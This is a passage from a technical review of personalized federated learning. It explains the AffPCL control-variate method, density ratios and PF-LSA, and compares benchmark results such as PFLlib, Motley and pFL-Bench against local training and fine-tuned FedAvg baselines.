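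Bias correction can't improve the estimate of a mean. Suppose the clinic that estimates its patients' mean recovery time has a helper that knows its own patients' mean $\mu_1$ exactly. For a patient with recovery time $z$, the clinic's stochastic gradient is $x-z$, the helper's is $x-\mu_1$, and the difference is $z-\mu_1$. If the clinic averages these differences over all its patients so far, it gets $c=\bar z-\mu_1$. The corrected helper gradient is then

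$$(x-\mu_1)-(\bar z-\mu_1)=x-\bar z.$$

The helper's mean has dropped out, and the clinic's model moves towards its own average, as it would in local training.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. For general non-convex losses, the theorem guarantees an average squared gradient of order $1/\sqrt{NT}$, which in long training is weaker than the $1/T$ that the clinic reaches alone. The correction is useful when finding the minimum is harder than learning a constant difference between gradients. Agent 0 can learn such a difference with a squared error of about $1/T$, but minimizing a complicated loss takes many more steps, and the helpers' gradients reduce that number.

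The simulation was closer to the clinic's problem because its loss was a parabola with the same noise everywhere. Agent 0 could probably have achieved much of the gain on its own by averaging its models over many steps.

### Comparing with the average agent on the same observation

Zhang and Azizan's method AffPCL, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, corrects each observation separately instead of averaging past differences. Each observation $s_i$ gives agent $i$ a noisy matrix $A(s_i)$ and vector $b_i(s_i)$ for its linear system. In linear regression with features $\phi$ and label $y$, $A=\phi\phi^\top$ and $b=\phi y$, so the update direction $A(s_i)x-b_i(s_i)$ is the gradient of the squared error. All agents use the same function $A$, but each can have its own $b_i$.

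Suppose first that all agents draw observations from the same distribution. Let $x_0$ be the average of their models and $b_0$ the average of the functions $b_i$. Agent $i$ updates its model by

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\Big[g_i(x_i)+g_0(x_0)-g_{0\to i}(x_0)\Big].$$

- $g_i(x_i)=A(s_i)x_i-b_i(s_i)$ is the agent's own stochastic gradient at its own model.
- $g_0(x_0)$ is the average of all $N$ agents' stochastic gradients at the average model. Its noise is small because each agent uses its own observation.
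- $g_{0\to i}(x_0)=A(s_i)x_0-b_0(s_i)$ is the gradient that an average agent would compute from agent $i$'s observation.

The last two have the same expected value, so adding one and subtracting the other leaves the update unbiased. But $g_{0\to i}$ comes from the same observation as $g_i$, so an unusual observation distorts both in a similar way, and the subtraction removes much of the noise. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a *control variate*.

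Suppose 20 hospitals draw their patients from the same population and each wants to know its mean cost per patient. Stays last 10 days on average, with a variance of 25. Hospital $i$ pays 1.1 (in thousands of euros) per day and the average hospital pays 1, so hospital $i$'s answer is 11. Here $A=1$ and $b_i(s)=1.1s$. In each step, the update moves the hospital's model towards

$$1.1\,s_i+(\text{average cost of all 20 new patients})-1\cdot s_i.$$

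This is the average cost plus $0.1s_i$, with an expected value of $10+1=11$. If the new patient stays 20 days, the hospital's own cost is 11 above its mean. The corrected value is 1.55 too high, with 1 from the extra term and 0.55 from the patient's share of the average. Over many patients, if the other hospitals' prices are close to 1, the variance of the corrected value is about 1.8, compared with 30 for the hospital's own costs.

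In effect, the agents learn the average problem together, and each agent has to learn by itself only how its own problem differs from the average. This difference is easier to learn when it is small. Fine-tuning also starts from a shared model, but each step after that has the full noise of the agent's own data.

To compute $g_{0\to i}$, hospital $i$ must know the average of all hospitals' $b_j(s)$ for its own patient $s$. Zhang and Azizan assume that $b_i(s)=\Phi(s)\theta_i$ with a known matrix $\Phi(s)$. The average of the $\theta_i$ is then a single shared model, which the agents learn by standard federated learning with a linear speedup.

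### The error rate

After $t$ observations per agent, the expected squared distance of agent $i$'s model from its optimum is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{t}\,\max\Big(\frac1N,\;\delta\Big),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the scale of the noise and how hard the system is to solve. The heterogeneity $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. It is the largest difference between any two agents' functions $b_i$, divided by twice the largest value that any of them takes. The corresponding bound for local training is $\kappa^2/t$. The table ignores constants.

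| $\delta$ | Error with 20 agents, relative to local training | Value of 1,000 observations, in observations for local training | Error with 200 agents, relative to local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3,300 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 0.8 |

At $\delta=0.05$, 20 agents are enough to get the full benefit, and adding another 180 doesn't help. At $\delta=0.3$, an agent gains as much as it would from two or three exact copies of itself.

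The constants matter for federations of this size. In the proof, the noise term for one corrected step is $144\sigma^2(1/N+2\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. The same kind of argument gives $2\sigma^2$ for an ordinary step. With these constants, the proof guarantees a gain only with more than 72 agents, even if they are identical. In the hospital example, the actual gain is much larger than the proof guarantees.

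Zhang and Azizan write that collaboration never does worse than local training, but this claim compares the bounds for the two methods. Suppose one hospital pays only 0.2 per day. Its own costs have a variance of 1, but its corrected value contains $-0.8s_i$ and has a variance of about 17. The theorem allows this because $\kappa$ depends on the largest costs of any hospital. Multiplying the correction $g_0-g_{0\to i}$ by 0.2 would remove the extra noise without adding bias, but the hospital would have to know how far to scale the correction down.

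### Agents with different data

If the agents draw observations from different distributions, $g_0$ and $g_{0\to i}$ no longer have the same expected value, and the correction itself adds bias. AffPCL therefore reweights the observations in the average. If $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s distribution and $\mu_0$ the mixture of all agents' distributions, the server multiplies agent $j$'s term by the *density ratio*

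$$\rho_i(s_j)=\frac{\mu_i(s_j)}{\mu_0(s_j)}.$$

Suppose 80% of hospital $i$'s patients are children, compared with 40% in the whole federation. When the server computes the average for this hospital, it gives each child a weight of $0.8/0.4=2$ and each adult a weight of $0.2/0.6=1/3$. The weighted average then represents the hospital's own mix of patients. The uneven weights increase its variance by about two thirds, so with 20 hospitals the variance is 8% of a single observation's instead of 5%.

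A weight cannot exceed $N$, because agent $i$'s own distribution makes up $1/N$ of the mixture. If a hospital instead reweighted its own gradients to match the federation, a patient of a kind it almost never sees could get a very large weight.

When the agents' distributions differ, the average of the personalized models no longer solves the average problem, so the agents also train a central model by standard federated learning and use it in place of $x_0$. The error rate has the same form, but $\delta$ is now the larger of the difference in objectives and the largest distance between two agents' distributions. That distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

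### An agent near the average but near nobody else

A more detailed version of the theorem replaces $\delta$ with agent $i$'s own distance from the average, in both its distribution and its expected objective. An agent can therefore get a linear speedup even if every other agent is very different from it.

Suppose ten hospitals pay 0.5 per day, ten pay 1.5, and one pays 1. The last has no close neighbour, but its price equals the average. Its own cost for any patient therefore equals the average hospital's cost for that patient, so the two cancel and it moves towards the average cost of all 21 new patients. The variance of that average is about 1.5, compared with 25 for the hospital's own costs. This hospital learns during training, by estimating $b_0$, that the others lie symmetrically around it, whereas the middle one of the 100 clinics had to know this beforehand.

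### Experiments with AffPCL

Zhang and Azizan tested AffPCL in three settings.

| | Synthetic systems | FEMNIST | SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Parameters per agent | 5 | 84 | 20 |
| Compared with | Local training, FedAvg, fine-tuning, pFedMe, Ditto, IFCA | Local training, FedAvg | Local training, FedAvg |
| Density ratios | Used | Not used | Estimated during training |

In the synthetic test, each agent's observations came from a normal distribution around its own centre, and every method ran ten times, for 60 steps each with a step size of 0.01. AffPCL matched FedAvg when the agents were identical and local training when they differed most, and its mean squared error was the lowest throughout. The heterogeneity levels are 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 in the main text, but the appendix lists those in the plotted results as 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Sixty steps is a short run,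 and fine-tuning used half of them to train the shared model. The competing methods also had fixed settings, such as a penalty of 15 for Ditto and pFedMe and ten clusters for IFCA.

Zhang and Azizan then varied the number of agents from 2 to 50 and the heterogeneity from 0.02 to 0.5. The combinations that gave equal error formed curves with the shape that $\max(1/N,\delta)$ predicts. At a heterogeneity of 0.7, an ordinary agent did about as well as with local training, while an agent they placed at the centre learned much faster than it would alone.

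The FEMNIST experiment trained a network on handwritten characters, froze it, and used its 84 output features for all agents. Each of ten users rated characters by a personal mixture of two questions, whether the character is a digit and whether it is a curved letter. The weight on the first question was 0.5 for everyone at a heterogeneity of 0 and ranged from 0 to 1 at the highest level. AffPCL had the lowest test error at all four heterogeneity levels (0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1), tying with FedAvg at 0. The agents communicated only once every 70 samples, so the method tolerated some local training between rounds.

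SARSA is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the future reward from taking each action in each state. In this experiment, ten agents chose among five actions in ten states, with different rewards and different rules for moving between states. Each agent estimated its state distribution by counting its visits to each state, and the agents computed the density ratios from these counts. AffPCL again had the lowest error at every level of heterogeneity, so the estimated ratios were good enough here, though having only ten states made them easy to estimate.

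The experiment was also an easy case because its discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count, was only 0.1. The theorem multiplies the heterogeneity $\delta$ by a factor $\nu$, which is 1 for linear regression but can be as large as $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ when agents learn the value of a fixed way of acting. With $\gamma=0.1$, $\nu$ is at most about 1.2. With $\gamma=0.9$ it could be 19, and a heterogeneity of 0.05 would then count as 0.95, which leaves almost no guaranteed gain.

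### What the agents have to share

The theory covers linear systems in which all agents use the same features. The SARSA test goes slightly beyond this because the agents' behaviour changes as they learn. The FEMNIST test fits the theory because the agents trained only the last layer on a frozen network. It is an open question whether the method works when agents train the whole network.

The analysis also assumes that the agents communicate after every observation. Each step sends up to four times as much data as a FedAvg step and takes six times as much computation per agent. A version with known density ratios sends 2.5 times as much data. With 100 agents, AffPCL sends up to 800 vectors of the model's size per step, while methods that compare gradients at every agent's model send up to 19,800. AffPCL scales far better because all agents compute the shared gradients at one central model.

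Privacy is a more serious problem. In the full algorithm, each agent sends its observation $s_i$ to the server along with three gradients, because the server needs the observation to calculate the weights. For a hospital, the observation could include a patient's age, symptoms and test results, which federated learning is supposed to keep at the hospital. An agent could send the $N$ weights for its observation instead, but then it would have to know every other agent's density ratio.

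### Why known density ratios matter

AffPCL goes beyond the limit of Even and colleagues, which counts only close agents, by assuming extra knowledge, above all the density ratios.

In the hard case behind that limit, only close clinics can help clinic $i$ find out which of two possible recovery shares is its own. If the density ratio is known, clinic $i$ can instead multiply it by the federation's recovery share, which all clinics together can estimate quickly. For example, if half of the federation's patients recovered and the ratio for a recovered patient is 1.2, clinic $i$'s share is $1.2\times0.5=0.6$.

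If the agents have to estimate the ratios, much of the advantage can disappear. Zhang and Azizan proved that for any estimator, with any number of agents and unlimited communication, there is a case in which the expected squared error of the ratio is at least

$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{96\,t},\;\delta_{\text{env}}^2\Big),$$

where $\delta_{\text{env}}$ is the largest distance between two agents' distributions. The number of agents doesn't appear in this limit. More agents give a better estimate of the mixture $\mu_0$, but agent $i$ still has to learn its own distribution $\mu_i$ from its own observations.

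The agents can avoid the limit if their distributions have more structure, for example if they differ in only a few of many categories, or if the agents can draw paired observations that usually coincide. For the general case, Zhang and Azizan assume an estimator of the ratios that already improves with $N$ and with similarity, at the same rate as the method.

Agents that differ only in their objectives don't need density ratios, but they also benefit from the assumption that an observation determines $b_i(s)$ exactly. A hospital that pays 22 for a 20-day stay knows after one bill that its price is 1.1. The only remaining uncertainty is how long patients stay, and every hospital's patients are equally informative about that. In the FEMNIST test, a single rated digit likewise reveals a user's preference. If the bills also contained random extra costs, one bill would no longer reveal the price.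 The extra costs would then be part of the observation, and the method would need density ratios again if these costs differed between hospitals.

### Mixing gradients without density ratios

Labbi, Mangold and Moulines (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA*, object that agents don't know density ratios in practice. Their method, PF-LSA, solves the same kind of linear systems without them. It also lets the matrix function $A$ differ between agents. Agent $i$ updates its model by

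$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\Big[\beta\,g_i(x_i)+(1-\beta)\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_j(x_j)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight on its own gradient. This is the all-for-all update of Even and colleagues with the same weight on every other agent, and it needs no more communication than FedAvg with one step per round.

Despite the equal weights, the models have no lasting bias. If they have all stopped changing, averaging the $N$ updates shows that the average gradient is zero. Each agent's update then reduces to $\beta g_i(x_i)$, so its own gradient must also be zero. This holds for any positive $\beta$.

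When $\beta$ is small, the models are slow to learn the differences between agents. Suppose $f_A(x)=x^2$, $f_B(x)=(x-10)^2$ and both models start at 5. The two gradients are 10 and −10, so they cancel in the average. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first step moves A's model only from 5 to 4.9. The model takes 114 steps to come within 0.5 of its optimum, compared with 11 for local training.

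In return, the noise term in the bound is proportional to $\beta+1/N$. With 20 agents and $\beta=1/20$, it is about a tenth as large as in local training with the same step size, but the differences between agents take about 20 times as long to learn. If the agents' solutions are close together, this delay matters little and they get a linear speedup. If the solutions are far apart, the agents have to take larger steps or train for longer, and Labbi and colleagues find that PF-LSA then learns at the rate of local training. The agents can run PF-LSA without knowing how different they are, but the best $\beta$ depends on how different they are.

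## Does personalized training beat simpler methods in practice?

Instead of using the methods described so far, agents can each train alone, or they can train a global model with FedAvg and then each fine-tune it on their own data. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it beats both. Many published comparisons leave out one or both baselines and report the gain over the plain global model, which is much easier to beat when agents differ. In Collins and colleagues' test with two classes per agent, for example, FedRep far outperformed the global model but not local training.

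### How benchmarks create heterogeneity

Most benchmarks divide one public dataset among simulated agents. A *pathological* split gives each agent only a few of the classes, such as two of the ten digits. A *Dirichlet* split draws each agent's share of each class at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the shares are. With $\alpha=0.01$, a few agents hold nearly all the examples of a class, while a large $\alpha$ gives every agent nearly the same mix of classes.

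The documentation of PFLlib, a library of federated learning methods, shows a Dirichlet split of the 70,000 MNIST digits among 20 agents. One agent has 3,628 images, all of zeros, and another has 5,653 images of seven different digits. If each agent ignored the images and always answered with its own most common digit, the agents would together be right on 72% of the images, whereas using the same digit for every agent would be right on at most 11%.

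A personalized model can do much better than the global model just by learning which classes appear in its agent's data. Local training also learns this from a few examples, so the improvement doesn't show that collaboration helped.

This also explains why accuracy can rise as agents become more different. Matsuda, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Personalized Federated Learning*, found that it often does. But Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *pFL-Bench*, saw almost all methods lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 as they split the data more unevenly.

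Natural splits avoid this problem, because each agent's data come from one person or place. PFLlib includes tissue images from five hospitals, photographs from 194 camera traps and motion data from 30 people. Agents then differ as real users and sites do, and may differ less than in an artificial split.

### PFLlib's ranking

*PFLlib* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the library with 29 personalized algorithms, 8 standard algorithms and 24 datasets. An earlier version of the paper (2023) compares 20 algorithms on artificial splits. The table gives some of the test accuracies from the 2023 version, in percent. AG News is a set of news articles in four classes.

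| Method | CIFAR-100, pathological | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet | AG News, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.0 | 31.9 | 87.1 |
| Per-FedAvg | 56.8 | 44.3 | 87.1 |
| FedAMP | 64.3 | 47.7 | 83.4 |
| Ditto | 67.2 | 52.9 | 91.9 |
| FedRep | 67.6 | 52.4 | 92.3 |
| FedDBE | 73.4 | 64.4 | 96.9 |

Every personalized method beat FedAvg by a wide margin on CIFAR-100, but FedAMP did worse than FedAvg on AG News. The comparison omits local training and fine-tuned FedAvg, so it ranks the personalized methods but doesn't show whether an agent needs any of them.

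The three best methods on CIFAR-100 (FedDBE, GPFL and FedCP) all come from the library's developers, who ran the comparison with GPFL's default settings. That may have favoured their own methods. The choice of network also affects how methods rank. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, FedAMP was one point ahead of pFedMe with a small network but four points behind with a larger one.

### Agents with different architectures

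PFLlib's developers have extended the library to agents whose networks differ. The extension, from 2025, has 12 datasets, 40 network architectures and ten methods. The methods differ in what agents exchange, since they can't average whole models:

- In LG-FedAvg, agents share the last layer and keep the rest private, the reverse of FedRep.
- In FedMRL, agents share a small extra model that each trains alongside its own.
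- In FD, agents share the average scores that their models give to examples of each class.
- In FedProto, agents share the average features of each class. FedTGP adds training on the server that makes the classes easier to tell apart.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first three columns, the agents' networks are of many kinds. In the last column, they are all Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with 1 to 16 layers.

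| Method | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet | Shakespeare, by role | AG News, Dirichlet | AG News, Transformers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG-FedAvg | 40.7 | 55.9 | 71.9 | 96.2 |
| FedMRL | 41.2 | 42.5 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| FD | 41.5 | 35.5 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
| FedProto | 36.3 | 13.2 | 47.2 | 95.9 |
| FedTGP | 46.9 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 96.0 |

FedTGP was the best of these on images but one of the worst on text. Networks with different architectures probably represent text so differently that averaging their features makes little sense, whereas their scores for the same classes remain comparable. On Shakespeare's plays, which split naturally into 118 roles, sharing the last layer did far better than methods that beat it elsewhere. The amount of data uploaded can matter as much as accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the agents together uploaded 0.34 megabytes per round with FD and 71 with FedMRL. Here too, the main comparisons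 don't include local training.

### Both baselines on natural splits

*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes both baselines and uses only natural splits. For phones and similar devices, it keeps some agents out of training. Each of these agents then personalizes a model on half of its examples and tests it on the other half. This imitates a released product, where most phones that receive a model took no part in training it.

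The table gives average accuracy in percent. HypCluster works like IFCA. The last column shows the share of agents for which fine-tuning lowered the global model's accuracy.

| Task | Agents | Local training | Global model | Fine-tuned global model | HypCluster | Worse after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 3,400 | 59.4 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 5% |
| Next word, Stack Overflow posts | 380,000 | 6.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 14% |
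| Photographs of landmarks | 1,262 | 17.3 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 57.3 | 6% |
| Next word, English and Spanish talks | 4,184 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 40% |

Local training did badly because each agent had only about 55 to 200 examples to train a whole network. Fine-tuning was the best method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, HypCluster correctly separated the English and Spanish speakers, but this made the models only 0.3 points more accurate than the global model.

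In the other tasks, it is unclear whether the clusters were meaningful. Wu and colleagues independently trained as many FedAvg models as HypCluster used and let each agent pick the best one. This did about as well as HypCluster on three of the four tasks. With HypCluster, all agents also tended to choose the same model after a few rounds.

The measured harm from fine-tuning is partly noise. Each agent tests on few examples, so even if fine-tuning changed nothing on average, almost half the agents would show a drop by chance. The 40% of agents that did worse on the bilingual task is close to that share. Agents with little data to fine-tune on were also more likely to do worse.

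Wu and colleagues ran a separate comparison for organisations, in which every agent takes part in every round. The first row shows accuracy in percent (higher is better), and the other two show mean squared error multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Task | Agents | Examples per agent | Local training | Global model | Fine-tuned global model | HypCluster | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
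| Vehicles, from road sensors (accuracy) | 23 | 1,900 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| School records (error) | 139 | 111 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Alzheimer's study images (error) | 9 | 5,405 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |

On the vehicle and school tasks, which used simple models, local training beat the global model, and the best collaborative method did little better. For the vehicles, 1,900 examples were enough to train a simple classifier well. The Alzheimer's task needed a neural network, and even with thousands of images per agent, fine-tuning the global model cut the error by 30% compared with local training. As with FedRep, the gain depended on how many examples an agent had relative to the number needed to train its model.

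### Agents that arrive after training

pFL-Bench covers 12 dataset variants and more than 20 variants of the methods. Chen and colleagues kept a fifth of the agents out of training and tested them as newcomers. The table shows accuracy in percent for agents that took part ("in") and for newcomers ("new"). SST-2 asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and PubMed asks for the class of each item in a network.

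| Method | FEMNIST, in | FEMNIST, new | SST-2, in | SST-2, new | PubMed, in | PubMed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 68.7 | – | 60.8 | – | 85.6 | – |
| FedAvg | 84.0 | 82.0 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 72.6 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 86.4 | 84.9 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| pFedMe | 87.5 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 86.9 | 71.6 |
| HypCluster | 83.8 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 61.3 | 87.2 | 75.4 |
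| Ditto | 88.4 | 2.2 | 52.0 | 46.8 | 87.3 | 2.8 |

On FEMNIST, Ditto was the best of these methods for agents that took part in training, but it performed close to random guessing for newcomers. Chen and colleagues explain that the original method doesn't specify what a newcomer should do, and that they left it unchanged. The newcomers' local models then diverged. This failure can therefore be avoided, for instance by starting each newcomer from the finished global model and minimising the penalised loss. The PubMed result is also weak evidence, since that dataset has only five agents, one of them a newcomer.

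Fine-tuned FedAvg was the best method in the table for newcomers on all three datasets. The agent needs only a little data to use it, whereas a method that learns collaboration weights must estimate them before it can help.

An agent's data may change after it personalizes its model. Wu and colleagues tested how personalized models would handle this by evaluating them on examples drawn from all test agents. The longer an agent fine-tuned, the better its model did on its own data and the worse it did on the examples from all test agents. As a remedy, *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that each agent train only the last layer first and then the whole network, because a badly fitted last layer would otherwise send misleading gradients into the shared features. The paper scores each model on its agent's own test data and on the test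 data of all the other agents.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues used about 13,000 training runs to search for the best settings for every method. But a model trained on all agents' pooled data reached only 74.5% on FEMNIST, compared with FedAvg's 84.0%. Pooled training normally does at least as well as FedAvg, so the search may not have found good settings for every method.

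pFL-Bench also added fine-tuning to methods that didn't originally include it. On FEMNIST, this raised HypCluster's accuracy from 83.8%, just below FedAvg, to 87.8%, above fine-tuned FedAvg. Almost all the best results in the benchmark came from such combinations. A new method that includes a final round of local training may therefore owe its advantage to that round, so a fair comparison would add it to the other methods too.

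The measure that researchers tune for also matters. In Motley, a moderately large learning rate for fine-tuning gave the best average accuracy, but a smaller one left fewer agents worse off. On the Stack Overflow task, agents did worse when each chose its own settings than when all used the same ones, because each had too few examples to choose reliably. On the Alzheimer's task, where each agent had thousands of images, choosing individually worked better.

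### Which findings have held up

Matsuda et al. and Chen et al. both concluded that no method is best in every setting. The 2025 tests with different architectures support this, since the best method on images did poorly on text.

Fine-tuned FedAvg has also remained hard to beat. Matsuda and colleagues found in 2022 that it often outperformed personalized methods. In 2025, neither FedAGHN nor DPFL beat it by more than 3 points. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) also trains a good global model and then fine-tunes it. Over five random seeds, it compares the fine-tuned models with personalized methods and three versions of local training, and concludes that a better starting model gives better personalized models.

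In FedeRiCo's test with separate groups of classes, however, fine-tuned FedAvg did worse than local training on two of three datasets. The global model may be a poor starting point when agents have little in common. Local training has proved harder to beat than early papers suggested, and Abourayya and colleagues found that many methods fail to do so.

### The average and the worst-off agent

Benchmarks differ in how they average results across agents. If a benchmark weights agents by their number of examples, a few large agents can determine the average. The table shows this for the SST-2 task, where agents held very different amounts of data. The last column gives the accuracy at the bottom of the range of agents. FedProx is FedAvg with a penalty for moving away from the global model.

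| Method | Average weighted by examples | Average with equal weights | Bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 60.8 | 59.4 | 0 |
| FedAvg | 74.9 | 76.3 | 44.9 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 74.1 | 75.4 | 31.1 |
| FedProx with fine-tuning | 79.9 | 58.7 | 4.2 |
| Ditto | 52.0 | 49.9 | 0 |

FedProx with fine-tuning had the highest weighted average of any federated method, but its equally weighted average was below that of local training. It evidently worked well for the large agents but hurt the small ones. Fine-tuning FedAvg barely changed either average but lowered the bottom accuracy by 14 points, probably because agents with only a few dozen examples overfitted.

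On FEMNIST, where agents have similar amounts of data, personalization helped the worst-off agents more than the average one. Bottom accuracy was 53% with local training, 69% with FedAvg, 72% after fine-tuning and 78% with Ditto. In Motley, fine-tuning also narrowed the spread between agents on two of the four device tasks.

A narrow spread isn't always good, because a method can achieve one by performing equally badly for every agent. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that collaboration harmed an agent, because its task may just be hard. Motley's count of agents that did worse uses the global model as its reference, so it doesn't measure negative transfer. An agent in that count may still do much better than it would alone.

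Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent protect itself by adopting the fine-tuned model only if it beats the old one by some margin on held-out examples. It could also include its locally trained model in the test. An agent with too few examples for a reliable test could keep the global model.

### Hospitals and other real sites

The extension of PFLlib includes a test in which five hospitals classified images of lymph-node tissue. Each hospital had its own network architecture and first trained alone until its model stopped improving. The hospitals then collaborated by exchanging average scores for each class, as in FD. Mean accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.1%, and all five hospitals improved. Sharing a small common model instead raised mean accuracy to 68.8%.

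The study used real data from multiple sites and the right baseline, but it used the same test set for all five hospitals. The results show how well the models handled patients from anywhere, which matters to a hospital that receives new kinds of patients. They don't show whether each hospital would diagnose its own usual patients better.

Philippenko and colleagues tested each agent on its own distribution. In their two medical tasks, with three and four agents, adaptive collaboration scored within 0.2 points of local training.

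*FedAvg for HAR* (2026) studies physical activity recognition. On a test set covering everyone, the global model scored 0.81, which was 0.08 lower than a model trained on pooled data. Local fine-tuning raised the agents' accuracy on their own data. The paper also reports an advantage over local training, but it tests the fine-tuned models on each agent's own data and the local models on everyone's data. Since a model usually does better on data like its training data, this comparison doesn't show how much an agent gained on its own task.

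Gains on real sites have ranged from none to a 30% reduction in error on the Alzheimer's task. These tests involve three to nine agents, too few to tell which kinds of site benefit.

### Do pretrained models shrink the differences?

There is good reason to expect personalized training to have less of an advantage when agents start from a public pretrained model. Methods such as FedRep mainly give agents a good representation, which the pretrained model already provides before they exchange anything. Local training then means fine-tuning that model, which is a much stronger baseline than training from scratch.

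So far the evidence is indirect. On AG News, the nine methods in PFLlib's extension that can handle text scored between 47% and 89% when agents had very different networks, and between 95% and 97% when all agents had Transformers, though of different sizes. That test compared architectures and didn't isolate the effect of pretraining. It also had no local-training baseline, so the agents might have reached 95% alone.

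The extension also tested collaboration among agents that had already trained their own networks on their own data. Besides the five hospitals, it used chest X-rays and colonoscopy images. Collaboration added 2.0 to 2.4 points on the X-rays and 0.3 to 0.7 on the colonoscopies, depending on the method. These gains are much smaller than those in the usual comparisons with FedAvg, but the test measured performance on all agents' data.

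The choice of method still matters with pretraining. In pFL-Bench, agents used a small pretrained language model for SST-2, and the federated methods in their original form ranged from 46% to 76%. Chen and colleagues suggest that Ditto's penalty may not work for such a complex model. A direct test would run the same methods, along with local training, from both random and pretrained starting points, but none of these experiments does that.

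### Use in products

Fine-tuning is the only personalized method for which the benchmark papers cite real-world use. Wu and colleagues cite reports from 2019 and 2021 that it worked well in applications on users' devices. One application, for speech recognition, also had rules for when a device should accept its personalized model.

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed product in which agents choose their own collaborators. Fine-tuning suits phones because it needs no record of earlier rounds and works even on a phone that never took part in training. Hospitals and companies are more likely to be the first users of learned collaboration weights because they can take part in every round.
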